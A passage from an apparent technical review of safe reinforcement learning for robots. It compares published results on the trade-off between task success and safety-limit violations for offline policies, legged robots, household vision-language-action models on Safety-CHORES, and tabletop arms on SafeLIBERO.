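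Lin and colleagues suspect that the data contain too few episodes this slow. Their theory requires at least e^(−ε) of the recorded behaviour to be within the budget, where ε limits how far the new policy may depart from the data. If ε is 3, that share is about 5%. TREBI did better at low budgets with datasets that included more slow episodes. The missing points would leave the left end of the plotted curve blank, even if a slower gait were easy to learn by practice.

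### Comparison with separately trained policies

A single policy could be worse than separately trained ones because one network has to learn many behaviours. It could also be better, because a robot that practises at lenient settings learns to reach the goal and can use this knowledge at strict settings.

Lee and colleagues made one direct comparison, on Goal with the point-like robot. They trained a policy with λ fixed at 0.6 for as many steps as DVAC and then ran DVAC at 0.6. By their penalised score, DVAC got 4.6 and the separate policy got 2.6. However, the separate policy had a return of 9.0 and a cost of 17.2, which gives

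$$\frac{9.0-0.6\times17.2}{1.6}\approx-0.8$$

The published scores must come from some other calculation, so the size of DVAC's advantage is hard to interpret. The comparison also covers only one setting.

The offline studies compare more budgets, but they also change the algorithm. Lin and colleagues retrained two older methods for each budget, and TREBI generally violated the limits less while earning a competitive reward. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL outperforms methods retrained for each budget. These results make it unlikely that accepting a budget as an input always greatly reduces performance, but gains from a better algorithm could hide a small reduction. BCRL would be convenient for measuring this reduction because training and testing take only a few minutes on one graphics card. Researchers could train a separate version for each of 25 budgets in an afternoon and plot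 the results against the single policy's curve.

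## Legged robots: speed against posture, torque and falling

A legged robot can fall even with no obstacle nearby, so most of its safety limits concern its own body. Success usually means walking at a commanded speed, and studies measure it by the robot's actual speed, the gap between commanded and actual speed, or how long the robot stays up. The robot violates a limit when its body tilts too far, a joint exceeds its allowed torque (twisting force), or a foot lands at the wrong moment. A fall usually ends the episode, so a robot that falls after a second looks safer than it is because it has had little time to break any other limit.

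### A surface instead of a curve

With several limits, each has its own budget, and the best return P depends on all of them. The coin-flip argument still holds, and every budget gets its own multiplier:

$$P(d') \le P(d) + \sum_i \lambda_i^*\,(d'_i - d_i)$$

The frontier is now a surface, which can be steep in one direction and flat in another. A plot that varies one budget and holds the others fixed shows a slice of it.

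Suppose an average tilt of t degrees allows a speed of at most 0.1t metres per second, and an average torque of q newton-metres allows at most 0.02q. The best speed is the smaller of these two limits. With a torque budget of 30, speed rises with the tilt budget up to a knee at 6° and then stays at 0.6 m/s. With a torque budget of 50, the knee moves to 10°. The knee's position on the tilt axis therefore depends on the torque budget, which a plot for a single torque budget would not show.

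Many studies of legged robots apply limits at every time step instead of on average. A robot that tilts up to 5° in half its episodes and up to 15° in the rest still needs a 15° limit, so a curve plotted against such a limit need not be concave. Plotting the share of time steps beyond a fixed threshold avoids this if all episodes are the same length.

Extra limits also make it rarer for one method to dominate another. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) trained a simulated Go1, a small four-legged robot, with eight costs and a budget of 2 for each. At each step, a cost is close to 0 well inside its boundary, 0.5 exactly on it, and close to 1 well beyond it. Their method, ACPO, starts with loose budgets. It alternates between raising the reward within the current budgets and lowering the costs without losing reward, then steers the policy to the final budgets.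 IPO penalises costs increasingly steeply as they approach the budget. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Reward | Cost: jerky commands | Cost: body rotation | Cost: vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| IPO, budgets tightened on a schedule | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 0.60 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.64 |
| PPO with an adjustable multiplier | 0.81 | 0.29 | 1.54 | 1.04 |

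None of these methods dominates another, so all four lie on the empirical frontier. If only one cost were counted, such as body rotation, IPO would dominate the method in the last row.

All four policies also stay below every budget. If they were optimal, they would lie on a flat part of the surface, but they evidently aren't, since ACPO got 9% more reward than IPO under the same budgets. IPO's reward dropped when the schedule tightened its budgets during training, which hints that the surface slopes. But Ma and colleagues report final results for only one set of budgets.

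The other five costs, including body tilt and joint torque, stayed near zero throughout training, so the surface is probably flat in those five directions at a budget of 2.

### Speed against energy at fixed limits

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) plots fronts for a simulated quadruped and biped, but the axes are two objectives, matching a commanded velocity and saving energy, rather than success and violation. The limits on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts stay fixed. A single policy takes the relative importance of the two objectives as an input, and only settings that meet all three limits count towards the front. The fronts therefore show how much accuracy the robot gives up to save energy at one level of safety, but not how much it would gain from looser limits.

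Sandy Huang, Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced this kind of problem in 2022. Their method, LP3, treats each limit as another objective and adjusts its weight until the robot meets the limit, much as a Lagrange multiplier does. Kim and colleagues instead look for an update that improves both objectives and respects the limits. If the robot is already breaking a limit, the update ignores the objectives until the robot complies. In Kim and colleagues' tests over five seeds, LP3 did about as well as their method on the quadruped but worse on the biped, which is harder to balance.

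The comparison uses hypervolume, the area between each front and a fixed reference point. Better coverage increases the hypervolume, but the hypervolume doesn't show whether a front has a knee. On a unit square, a dense straight front from corner to corner encloses an area of 0.5, about the same as a single policy that scores 0.71 on both objectives. The two robots' fronts can't be compared with each other, because the quadruped's energy score uses joint torques and the biped's uses the size of its motor commands.

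### A tilt limit that costs no speed

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped, the Unitree B1, to walk forward without rolling or pitching by more than 0.2 radians, about 11°. Their method, ROGER, recalculates the penalty weights at every time step. If pᵢ is a cautious estimate of tilt as a share of its limit, the penalties together get the weight

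$$\Delta = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

and speed gets the remaining 1 − Δ. With roll at half its limit and no pitch, speed keeps 75% of the weight. With roll and pitch both at 71% of their limits, it gets nothing, so the robot faces a stricter rule than the two separate limits. With eight limits, as on the Go1, the speed reward would vanish once every quantity reached about 35% of its limit.

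Each method was trained for 500 episodes, at least ten times. A robot rewarded only for speed tilted by more than 30° and had an estimated violation probability of 0.85 during training. Fixed barrier penalties, which act mainly near the limit, reduced the estimate to between 0.16 and 0.60, and a gradient-updated multiplier reduced it to 0.02. A plain fixed penalty did far better, with three violations in 25,000 steps. CRPO, which ignores the reward whenever the robot exceeds a limit, had no violations in 25,000 steps, and ROGER had one in 50,000.

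The estimates come from a smooth curve fitted to the recorded tilts, which is reasonable for a figure like 0.85 but useless for rare events. For the plain penalty, the fit gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹², or one violation in 500 billion steps, although the robot had already had three violations.

ROGER's final speed was 0.6 m/s, double the speed of about 0.3 m/s for the plain penalty and CRPO. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong incorrectly call this 50% more.

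These results include only one point per method, all at the same tilt limit, so they don't trace a curve. The comparison also uses only the penalty settings that did well in a preliminary search. The two axes describe different policies, because the violations cover all of training while the speed comes from the last episode. A robot that often exceeds the tilt limit early in training and then learns a level gait still gets a bad violation score.

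The robot trained only for speed finished no faster than ROGER, so at this stage of training the tilt limit did not reduce speed. ROGER's theory assumes that the best gait incurs no penalty. If that is true here, the frontier is flat almost down to zero violations, and the slower methods were slow because of how they learn. They might have caught up later, since ROGER itself sped up from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s in the second half of training.

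In a further test on a simulated hopper, halving the limits on tilt and torque delayed learning, but the robot still travelled forward.

### Limits that every stride uses up

Limits on joint acceleration and energy use should reduce a legged robot's performance more than limits on tilt, because walking requires the robot to accelerate its joints and use energy but not to tilt much. Two humanoid studies from 2026 vary how strict the acceleration and energy limits are.

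Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, limit how abruptly a Unitree G1 humanoid may move, with tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. During training, a joint close to its limit creates a chance that the robot forfeits all future reward. This chance starts to rise when the joint reaches a fraction ρ of its limit, in proportion to

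$$\phi = 1-(1-u)^{\kappa},\qquad u=\frac{x-\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where x is the share of the limit in use. At ρ = 0.7, a joint at 85% of its limit has u = 0.5, so φ is 0.75 for κ = 2 and 0.98 for κ = 6. The table averages four published violation rates, for joint acceleration and abrupt commands in the upper and lower body. Each rate is the share of steps in which at least one joint broke the limit.

| Setting | Mean violation rate | Speed error (m/s) | Return for tracking speed |
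|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 6, ρ = 0.7 | 0.03% | 0.38 | 34.5 |
| κ = 3, ρ = 0.7 | 0.03% | 0.35 | 35.0 |
| κ = 2, ρ = 0.7 | 0.13% | 0.30 | 35.0 |
| κ = 2, ρ = 0.9 | 0.18% | 0.30 | 37.2 |
| κ = 2, ρ = 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.40 | 27.5 |
| Strong fixed smoothness penalty | 0.20% | 0.30 | 36.0 |
| Weak fixed smoothness penalty | 6.5% | 0.28 | 39.0 |

Allowing the violation rate to rise from 0.03% to 0.13% cuts the speed error by 0.05 m/s, while allowing it to rise further to 6.5% cuts the error by only another 0.02 m/s. Per percentage point of violations, the error falls more than a hundred times as fast over the first range as over the second. This is the clearest sign in any of these legged studies of a steep region near the strictest settings.

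The bend is in a different place when performance is measured by return. Return hardly changes between 0.03% and 0.13%, jumps by 2.2 between 0.13% and 0.18%, and then rises slowly. Both versions still bend below 0.2%.

It is less clear that the steep part of the frontier comes from the task, because this sweep changes only the shape of the penalty, not the limits. Panchal and colleagues think κ = 6 does badly because the penalty is almost the same throughout the danger zone, which leaves the robot little to learn from. With ρ = 0.5, training collapsed and the robot violated its limits far more often, even though this setting's penalty starts earliest and should make it the most cautious.

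Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, vary the energy that the leg motors of BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid robot, may use while it walks at 0.1 m/s for 24 seconds. Ordinary training gave a stable walk that used about 100 joules. They then tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, with ten seeds each. Of these, 60 joules was the lowest at which the robot learned, within 1,500 rounds of training, to stay upright about as long as with ordinary training. A finer search found that 50 also works. The curve of time upright against energy is therefore roughly flat down to 50 joules and drops somewhere between 50 and 40.

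The apparent knee may only mean that BRUCE needs more than 1,500 rounds to learn a very economical gait. A robot that stood still would use almost no motor energy and would probably stay up unless something pushed it, so staying upright does not require 50 joules. Falling also saves energy, because a robot that uses 2.5 watts and falls after eight seconds has used only 20 joules.

Huang and colleagues also trained for three target speeds, with a higher energy limit for each, and tested the trained policies in three simulators. The slopes below are in metres per second gained per extra watt.

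| Simulator | Target 0.1 m/s | Target 0.15 m/s | Target 0.2 m/s | First slope | Second slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 0.103 at 2.20 W | 0.162 at 2.24 W | 0.213 at 2.85 W | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| MuJoCo | 0.100 at 2.00 W | 0.157 at 2.71 W | 0.204 at 2.85 W | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Gazebo | 0.093 at 2.37 W | 0.154 at 2.97 W | 0.216 at 3.51 W | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The curve has a sharp knee in Isaac Gym, bends the opposite way in MuJoCo and is nearly straight in Gazebo. Variation between repeated runs is far too small to explain these differences. A knee in a three-point curve from one simulator may therefore come from that simulator's physics.

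### Adding limits and tightening them

The humanoid robot BRUCE normally trains with two limits, one on energy and one that keeps its gait symmetrical. When Huang and colleagues added limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and self-collision, the robot fell much sooner. They suggest that humanoids have far fewer acceptable ways to move than quadrupeds because humanoids balance on a much smaller area.

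But they set the three new limits at the values the two-limit policy had already reached. That policy therefore meets all five limits, or very nearly, so the best five-limit policy should stay up about as long. Almost all of the loss in time upright must come from training. They point to the very different sizes of the constrained quantities and to the difficulty of predicting self-collisions from joint angles.

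Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, address this training problem with an update rule that stays stable when several limits pull in similar or opposing directions. When they narrowed the range of acceptable behaviour, their method lost about 21% of its return and still met every limit. The comparison methods lost between 26% and 49% and often broke limits. A frontier can therefore look steep under strict limits partly because the algorithm handles them poorly. A percentage loss between two settings also can't be converted into a slope without knowing how far apart the settings are.

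### Single points on real robots

The hardware tests give one point per method. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a real B1 robot from scratch five times, for 300 episodes each, and it never fell. It reached 0.3 m/s by episode 250 and kept its tilt below 10°, while dragging a 15-kilogram safety frame on slack ropes. They used the same tilt limit as in simulation and didn't try a looser one.

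Trained with an energy limit, the physical BRUCE robot walked at 0.122 m/s on 1.75 watts. With ordinary training it needed 3.91 watts at 0.126 m/s, and with a conventional model-based controller it needed 9.12 watts at 0.124 m/s. Huang and colleagues chose runs with similar speeds to make the comparison fair, so the three points can't show how speed rises with energy use.

Panchal and colleagues tested one setting, κ = 2 and ρ = 0.7, on a real G1 over carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. The robot shook less than those trained with other methods, and it carried a 1.2-kilogram load without an operator stepping in, which a comparison robot could not do. They report no speed error for these walks, so the hardware results measure violations but not success.

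Simulation studies often use a single setting too. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which two robots carry a load through a gap, compares its methods at one fixed set of reward and cost weights.

Measuring the curve on hardware wouldn't take long. BRUCE's published figures come from ten walks of ten seconds per method, so repeating this at all five energy budgets would take less than ten minutes of walking, plus time to reset the robot after falls.

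## Household mobile robots: vision-language-action models on Safety-CHORES

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Safety-CHORES, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for training and testing vision-language-action models (VLAs). The benchmark counts both collisions and disturbed objects.

The robot is a simulated Stretch RE1, a wheeled base with one arm. It receives a written instruction and images from two cameras, and at each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as driving forward 20 cm or raising its arm. In Safety-ObjNav it has to find an object in a house with several rooms. In Safety-PickUp it starts in front of a surface and has to pick up an object, and Safety-Fetch combines the two. An episode lasts at most 600 steps. The tests use 200 Safety-ObjNav tasks, 171 Safety-PickUp tasks and 172 Safety-Fetch tasks, in houses that the robot hasn't seen in training.

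The cost rises by 1 when the robot gets stuck in a narrow corner, hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see, knocks over fragile items near its target, topples a precariously placed object, or touches dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. A violation that unfolds over several steps adds 1 at its last step. All violations count equally, so knocking a knife off a table adds as much as one step of pushing against a wall.

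### A budget of 20%

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a model that learned household tasks by imitation, and trains it further with a separate adjustable multiplier for each type of cost. Zhang and colleagues set the cost budget at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe's training settled. FLaRe fine-tunes the same starting model without any safety limit. They also tested FLaRe-RS, which uses a fixed penalty weight of 1. The table gives success rates, with cost in brackets.

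| Method | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (one version), imitation only | 43.0% (13.5) | 86.0% (10.3) | 14.0% (14.0) |
| FLaRe, unconstrained | 82.2% (12.4) | 91.2% (7.1) | 60.5% (43.4) |
| FLaRe-RS, penalty weight 1 | 75.0% (4.8) | 91.8% (7.5) | 45.0% (18.2) |
| SafeVLA, 20% budget | 86.5% (1.9) | 92.8% (0.4) | 63.7% (8.1) |

SafeVLA dominates every other method on all three tasks. It succeeds in only three to nine more episodes per task than FLaRe, which could be chance, but the drop in cost is far too large to be chance. The 83.58% reduction in Zhang and colleagues' abstract matches the drop in total cost over the three tasks, and more than two thirds of FLaRe's total comes from Fetch. The reductions on the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%.

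Without SafeVLA's results, FLaRe and FLaRe-RS would look like two points on a gently sloping frontier. FLaRe-RS's fixed penalty cuts the safety cost by 62% on ObjNav and loses 7 points of success. On Fetch, it cuts the safety cost by 58% and loses 15.5 points. Most of the lost success came from how the robot learned, but an engineer with only these results might conclude that safety in household tasks requires it.

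The fixed penalty didn't reduce the total cost on PickUp. An earlier version of the paper splits the cost into collisions that could damage the robot and disturbances of other objects. With the penalty, the disturbance cost fell from 1.55 to 0.28, but the collision cost rose from 5.5 to 7.2. On ObjNav, SafeVLA's collision cost is 86% below FLaRe's, and its disturbance cost is about 50% below. Since collisions make up nearly all of the total, a curve of success against total cost shows very little about disturbances of other objects.

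### Three budgets on one task

Zhang and colleagues varied the cost budget on ObjNav, setting it to 50%, 20% and 10% of FLaRe's cost of 12.4, or about 6.2, 2.5 and 1.2. The cost stayed within the budget each time, so all three points lie in the left half of a plot whose cost axis runs to 12.4. The 20% setting had a cost of 1.9 and a success rate of 86.5%.

The frontier can rise by at most 13.5 percentage points to the right of that point, because success can't exceed 100%. Averaged over the range from a cost of 1.9 to the 50% budget, that is at most about 3 points of success per unit of cost. Any steep stretch must lie at lower costs, and a sweep with only one tighter setting can't locate it.

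On PickUp, the 20% budget looks loose, since it allows a cost of 1.4 and SafeVLA's cost is 0.37. If that policy were optimal, the frontier would already be flat at the budget.

Changes in the robot's surroundings can also shift a policy's success and cost without retraining. In the earlier version, new colours for walls, floors and doors raised SafeVLA's cost on Fetch from 9.0 to 15.3, against a budget of 8.7, while success fell by less than 4 percentage points.

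### Changing the trade-off with the weights fixed

A trained VLA assigns a probability to each possible action, and the program that runs the model samples one. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) change how the program chooses an action without changing the model.

They observe that a harmless action can lead to a dead end. For each action a, they define Z(a), which in its simplest form is the probability that the robot finishes the task safely if it takes a and then follows the unchanged model. The ideal rule weights each action by π(a)·Z(a), where π(a) is the model's own probability. In one of their examples, the model gives four actions probabilities of 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27. The first action is unsafe, and the second leads to a dead end. The third leads to safe completion a quarter of the time, and the fourth always does. The rule therefore gives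 the two most likely actions zero weight and the fourth twice the weight of the third.

Calculating Z exactly would take far too long on a moving robot. Their practical method, VICS-G, steps in only when the drawn action looks suspect, for example because it repeats a move that just failed. It then picks the highest-scoring action from the drawn one and the model's 12 likeliest, after filtering out those that look unsafe or premature:

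$$S(a)=\log\pi(a)+\rho(a)+0.1\,z(a)$$

The term ρ penalises risky and repeated moves, and z is a rough estimate of which actions still allow the robot to finish safely. Suppose the robot just moved forward for the only time in the past five steps, and the move failed and incurred a cost. With the published coefficients, ρ then puts another forward move at least 4.4 below an untried turn, and z widens the gap by 0.33. The turn therefore scores higher even if the model gives it one-hundredth the probability of the forward move.

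Nguyen and colleagues compare VICS-G with three alternatives. Plain sampling draws from the model as usual. RCD applies log π + ρ at every step, not only when an action is suspect. VICS-S adds hand-written rules for each task. The researchers ran all four methods on a model trained for task success and on a safety-trained SafeVLA model.

| Task and model | Plain sampling | RCD | VICS-G | VICS-S |
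|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp, task-trained | 89.4% (1.66) | 77.5% (0.93) | 89.4% (1.63) | 90.0% (1.18) |
| PickUp, safety-trained | 92.5% (0.40) | 85.0% (0.26) | 93.1% (0.34) | 92.5% (0.34) |
| ObjNav, task-trained | 78.0% (7.97) | 67.5% (0.93) | 75.5% (3.39) | 77.0% (4.20) |
| ObjNav, safety-trained | 85.0% (1.12) | 81.5% (0.26) | 85.0% (0.86) | 84.0% (1.01) |
| Fetch, task-trained | 48.8% (15.05) | 30.8% (2.97) | 51.2% (10.78) | 52.3% (8.12) |
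| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% (3.47) | 36.6% (1.74) | 55.8% (3.01) | 58.7% (4.79) |

In two rows, the four decoders form a complete concave curve. On ObjNav with the task-trained model, success rises by 3.3 points per unit of cost from RCD to VICS-G, by 1.9 from VICS-G to VICS-S, and by 0.3 from VICS-S to plain sampling. On Fetch with the safety-trained model, the decoders fall in a different order and the curve bends more sharply. Its slope is 15 points per unit of cost from RCD to VICS-G, then 2.5 and 1.3 over the next two segments, which puts a knee at a cost of about 3. Each flatter segment depends on only two or three episodes, so only the drop from steep to flat is reliable. The four points also come from different decision rules rather than from varying a single parameter.

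Safety training shifts the curve further than any of the decoders does. For every result with the task-trained model, some decoder on the safety-trained model has a higher success rate and a lower cost.

On ObjNav, RCD reaches 81.5% success with the safety-trained model at a cost of 0.26, about a tenth of the 20% budget, so a looser limit can add at most 18.5 points. The frontier either rises very steeply below 0.26 or is already high at zero, and in both cases the 20% budget is on a nearly flat stretch, not at a knee. However, RCD gets collision and cost information from the simulator that SafeVLA has to infer from its cameras, so a robot with only cameras might need a somewhat looser limit.

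Nguyen and colleagues also varied the weight on z from 0 to 0.2. Raising the weight from 0 to the default of 0.1 left success unchanged in three of the six rows and lowered it by 3 points on ObjNav with the task-trained model. The average cost fell in four rows, but every 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. This fits the calculation in the forward-move example, where nearly all of the result comes from ρ.

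### Gating the reward

Tayal and Nambi go back to retraining the model. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a multiplier pushes the robot towards caution everywhere, including places where nothing can go wrong. They train a second network, the safety critic Q, to estimate the worst safety margin that lies ahead after an action. The critic then decides what the robot learns from each situation:

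$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}\text{reward loss} & \text{if } Q>\delta\\ -\beta\,Q & \text{if } Q\le\delta\end{cases}$$

In safe situations the robot learns only to finish the task, and in unsafe ones only to get back to safety. The margin comes from a vision-language model that rates camera frames on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The method still uses a cost budget, and β rises while the average cost exceeds it. For Fetch, the budget is 8.67, exactly 20% of FLaRe's cost.

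Tayal and Nambi use two Safety-CHORES tasks and three other simulated environments. In Dubins-VL, a car drives at constant speed and can only steer. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot drives past a cylinder to a coloured ball. In Franka-Reach, an arm reaches around a cylinder. The table gives success, with cost in brackets. VisionCBF is an earlier safety filter.

| Method | Dubins-VL | TurtleBot-Nav | ObjNav | Fetch | Franka-Reach |
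|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 8% (45.7) | 30% (22.2) | 45% (13.2) | 15% (14.1) | 10% (45.0) |
| SafeVLA | 22% (2.66) | 34% (14.6) | 59% (1.82) | 34% (8.98) | 34% (13.4) |
| VisionCBF | 18% (1.31) | 38% (12.1) | 24% (1.22) | 18% (6.34) | 29% (6.8) |
| ShieldVLA | 32% (1.30) | 54% (6.90) | 68% (1.44) | 49% (5.50) | 45% (3.50) |
| ShieldVLA's critic with true distances | 38% (1.13) | – | – | – | – |

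Tayal and Nambi present this as an evaluation of the Pareto frontier, but each method contributes only one point per environment. In every environment except ObjNav, one method dominates all the others, so the empirical frontier is a single point and has no slope. On ObjNav, VisionCBF stays on the frontier because its cost is slightly lower than ShieldVLA's. However, a robot that refused 15% of its tasks at random and ran ShieldVLA on the rest would match VisionCBF's cost with a higher success rate, 58%, assuming that refused tasks add no cost.

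Computing time helps explain the single points. One ShieldVLA run takes about 400 GPU-hours on ObjNav and 700 on Fetch, so one run at each of 25 budgets on ObjNav alone would take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

Tayal and Nambi do sweep one setting on Dubins-VL, the threshold δ, with the critic held fixed:

| Threshold δ | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.57 |
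| 0.15 | 41% | 0.08 |

At the default threshold of 0.20, success falls to 37%. The loosest setting is dominated, and across the other three, cost falls by 90% while success falls by 5 points. With 200 test episodes, chance alone moves a success rate by 3 or 4 points, so the curve could be flat over this range. The main results list 32% success at a cost of 1.30 for the same threshold. Both figures are worse than the sweep's at 0.15, so the two sets of results probably come from different training runs.

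### Two tests of ShieldVLA's parts

On TurtleBot-Nav, Tayal and Nambi replaced the gate with a penalty based on the same critic. Success dropped from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. They credit the gate with sparing the robot a penalty in safe situations, but their penalty, λ·max(0, −Q), is also zero whenever the critic rates a situation as safe. The main difference is in unsafe situations, where the penalised robot keeps optimising for reward and the gated one stops. The comparison covers one environment and one budget of 3, and both versions' costs are more than double that budget.

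They also replaced the graded safety ratings with a plain signal for collision or no collision:

| Safety signal | TurtleBot-Nav | ObjNav | Fetch | Franka-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision or not | 31% (2.80) | 65% (1.60) | 60% (7.14) | 25% (1.20) |
| Graded ratings | 54% (6.90) | 68% (1.44) | 49% (5.50) | 45% (3.50) |

The plain signal makes task performance collapse in two of the four environments, TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, not three as Tayal and Nambi state. On ObjNav the loss is 3 points, and on Fetch the plain signal gives the higher success rate. Graded ratings dominate the plain signal only on ObjNav. In the other three environments the two signals form a short frontier, with slopes of 5.6 points of success per unit of cost on TurtleBot-Nav, 6.7 on Fetch and 8.7 on Franka-Reach.

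On TurtleBot-Nav (budget 3) and Franka-Reach (budget 2), the robot with the plain signal meets its budget, but the robot with graded ratings doesn't. Ray and colleagues' ranking rule puts meeting the budget first, so it would reverse the paper's conclusion in both cases.

### Counting only clean successes

SafeVLA looks much weaker in ShieldVLA's results than in its own paper, although its cost is nearly the same:

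| Task | Zhang and colleagues | Tayal and Nambi |
|---|---|---|
| ObjNav | 86.5% (1.85) | 59% (1.82) |
| Fetch | 63.7% (8.08) | 34% (8.98) |

Tayal and Nambi say they report the safe success rate, which is stricter than the rate Zhang and colleagues report, since theirs counts every completed task. The costs suggest that both papers describe the same or very similar policies. For example, the cost of 8.98 on Fetch equals the sum of the collision and disturbance costs that the earlier version of *SafeVLA* lists for its undisturbed test houses.

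The change of definition alone could explain the gap on Fetch. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a safety-trained SafeVLA model on 172 Fetch tasks, it finished 98, but only 49 without a violation. Counting only violation-free completions therefore halves the success rate, which is similar to the gap between 63.7% and 34%.

The unconstrained results don't fit this explanation. Tayal and Nambi report 45% success at a cost of 13.2 on ObjNav and 15% at 14.1 on Fetch. Zhang and colleagues report almost exactly the same ordinary success rates and costs for the imitation-only SPOC model, 43% at 13.5 and 14% at 14.0. A strict count should have been lower. Tayal and Nambi's appendix also defines success on Dubins-VL as reaching the goal. The results may therefore mix two definitions of success, and the unconstrained model may not have had the fine-tuning that raised FLaRe to 82.2% on ObjNav. SafeVLA's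 lead over the unconstrained model on this plot can't be attributed to a safety limit.

A strict count changes the shape of a curve as well as its height, as the Fetch run by Nguyen and colleagues shows on identical tasks. The run includes VICS-R, which adds one early decision to VICS-G. For that decision, VICS-R simulates four continuations of each of up to three actions and takes the action that most often leads to a clean finish.

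| Decoder | Finished | Finished with no violation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | 40.1% | 28.5% | 1.44 |
| VICS-R | 58.7% | 30.2% | 3.12 |
| VICS-G | 58.7% | 27.9% | 3.23 |
| Plain sampling | 57.0% | 28.5% | 4.05 |

Moving from RCD to VICS-R raises ordinary success by 11 points per unit of cost, but it raises strict success by only 1 point, a total difference of three episodes. RCD looks badly overcautious on ordinary success and nearly as good as the best method on strict success because the tasks it gives up would, on balance, have included a violation anyway. This is probably because ρ in the scoring rule lowers the score of every action except those that end the task after a step that incurs cost, so RCD tends to quit.

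When success is counted strictly, a robot does best to stop at its first violation, because the episode can no longer count as a success and continuing can only add cost. If the first violation costs 1 and the robot notices it, a policy with a strict success rate of S can keep that rate at an average cost of at most 1 − S. ShieldVLA could then keep its 68% on ObjNav at a cost of at most 0.32, compared with the 1.44 it incurred. The true frontier for strict success therefore levels off at some cost below 1, whatever the task. A policy that quits this way would dominate on this plot, although few people would want a household robot that abandons the dishes after brushing against a chair.

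The same applies to *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark that plots strict success against cumulative cost, if its violations cost 1 each. Its baseline models had costs between 0.18 and 0.39, low enough that a trade-off could still appear. The share of successes that were unsafe ranged from 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT to 37.5% for ACT, an older imitation method, so a strict count widens the gap between those two models. High ordinary success does not guarantee a small share of unsafe successes. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, 38% to 56% of successful episodes on a set of kitchen tasks broke at least one safety rule, and fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still had violations in 18% to 28% of their episodes.

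## Robot arms at a table: SafeLIBERO and collision penalties

SafeLIBERO tests whether a robot arm can do tabletop tasks without hitting the objects in its way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) created it by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object the arm has to handle, and at Level II it stands in the arm's path. The tasks fall into four groups, Spatial, Goal, Object and Long, and each task has 50 episodes at each level. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the arm can knock something over and still succeed.

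*SafeDojo*, from June 2026, trains a VLA for these tasks inside a video model that imagines what the cameras would see. One network scores the imagined frames for success, and another predicts the probability of contact at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the cost budget is 0.2. From each starting scene, the system imagines 16 attempts and favours those with a high value of

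$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here r and c are an attempt's reward and cost, the bars and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the 16 attempts, and η is the Lagrange multiplier. Because costs are divided by their σ, the penalty per unit of cost depends on how much costs vary within the group as well as on η. A group with costs between 0.01 and 0.02 therefore pushes the policy towards caution as hard as one with costs between 0.1 and 0.2.

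### Four starting values for one multiplier

*SafeDojo* compares four starting values of η on one Spatial task, putting a bowl on a plate. The table also includes a run with η held fixed and one without the safety constraint.

| Setting | Success | Safe success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| η starts at 0.1 | 46% | 38% | 8–62% |
| η starts at 0.2 | 74% | 58% | 28% |
| η starts at 0.3 | 60% | 48% | 12–52% |
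| η starts at 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 10–74% |
| η fixed at 0.3 | 68% | 46% | 22–54% |
| No safety constraint | 40% | 34% | 6–66% |

The ranges in the last column follow from the other two columns. Every success that isn't safe includes a collision, and no safe success does, so a policy with 46% success and 38% safe success collides in at least 8% of episodes and at most 62%. The exact figure for 0.2 comes from the main results, which list the same two success rates for this task. The policy that started at 0.2 has the highest success and safe success, but it dominates the others on a plot of success against collisions only if they collide in at least 28% of episodes, and any of them might collide less often. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests another safety filter on SafeLIBERO, avoids this uncertainty by listing success, collision and safe success rates together.

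The rise and fall of success can't be the shape of the true frontier. All four starting values of η have the same budget, so perfect training would reach the same best return from each. But training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and each update changes η by 0.05 times the gap between the average cost and the budget. Since the cost can't be negative, η falls by at most 0.01 per update. A run that starts at 0.6 needs at least 40 updates to get down to 0.2, and about 80 at the chosen policy's cost of 0.101. *SafeDojo* also attributes the differences to the short training, because the starting value affects what the robot tries early on.

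The chosen policy also uses only half of its budget, which an optimal policy would do only if the limit did not reduce its performance. The run without a constraint is another sign of imperfect training, because its success rate was 20 points lower than that of the run that started at 0.3.

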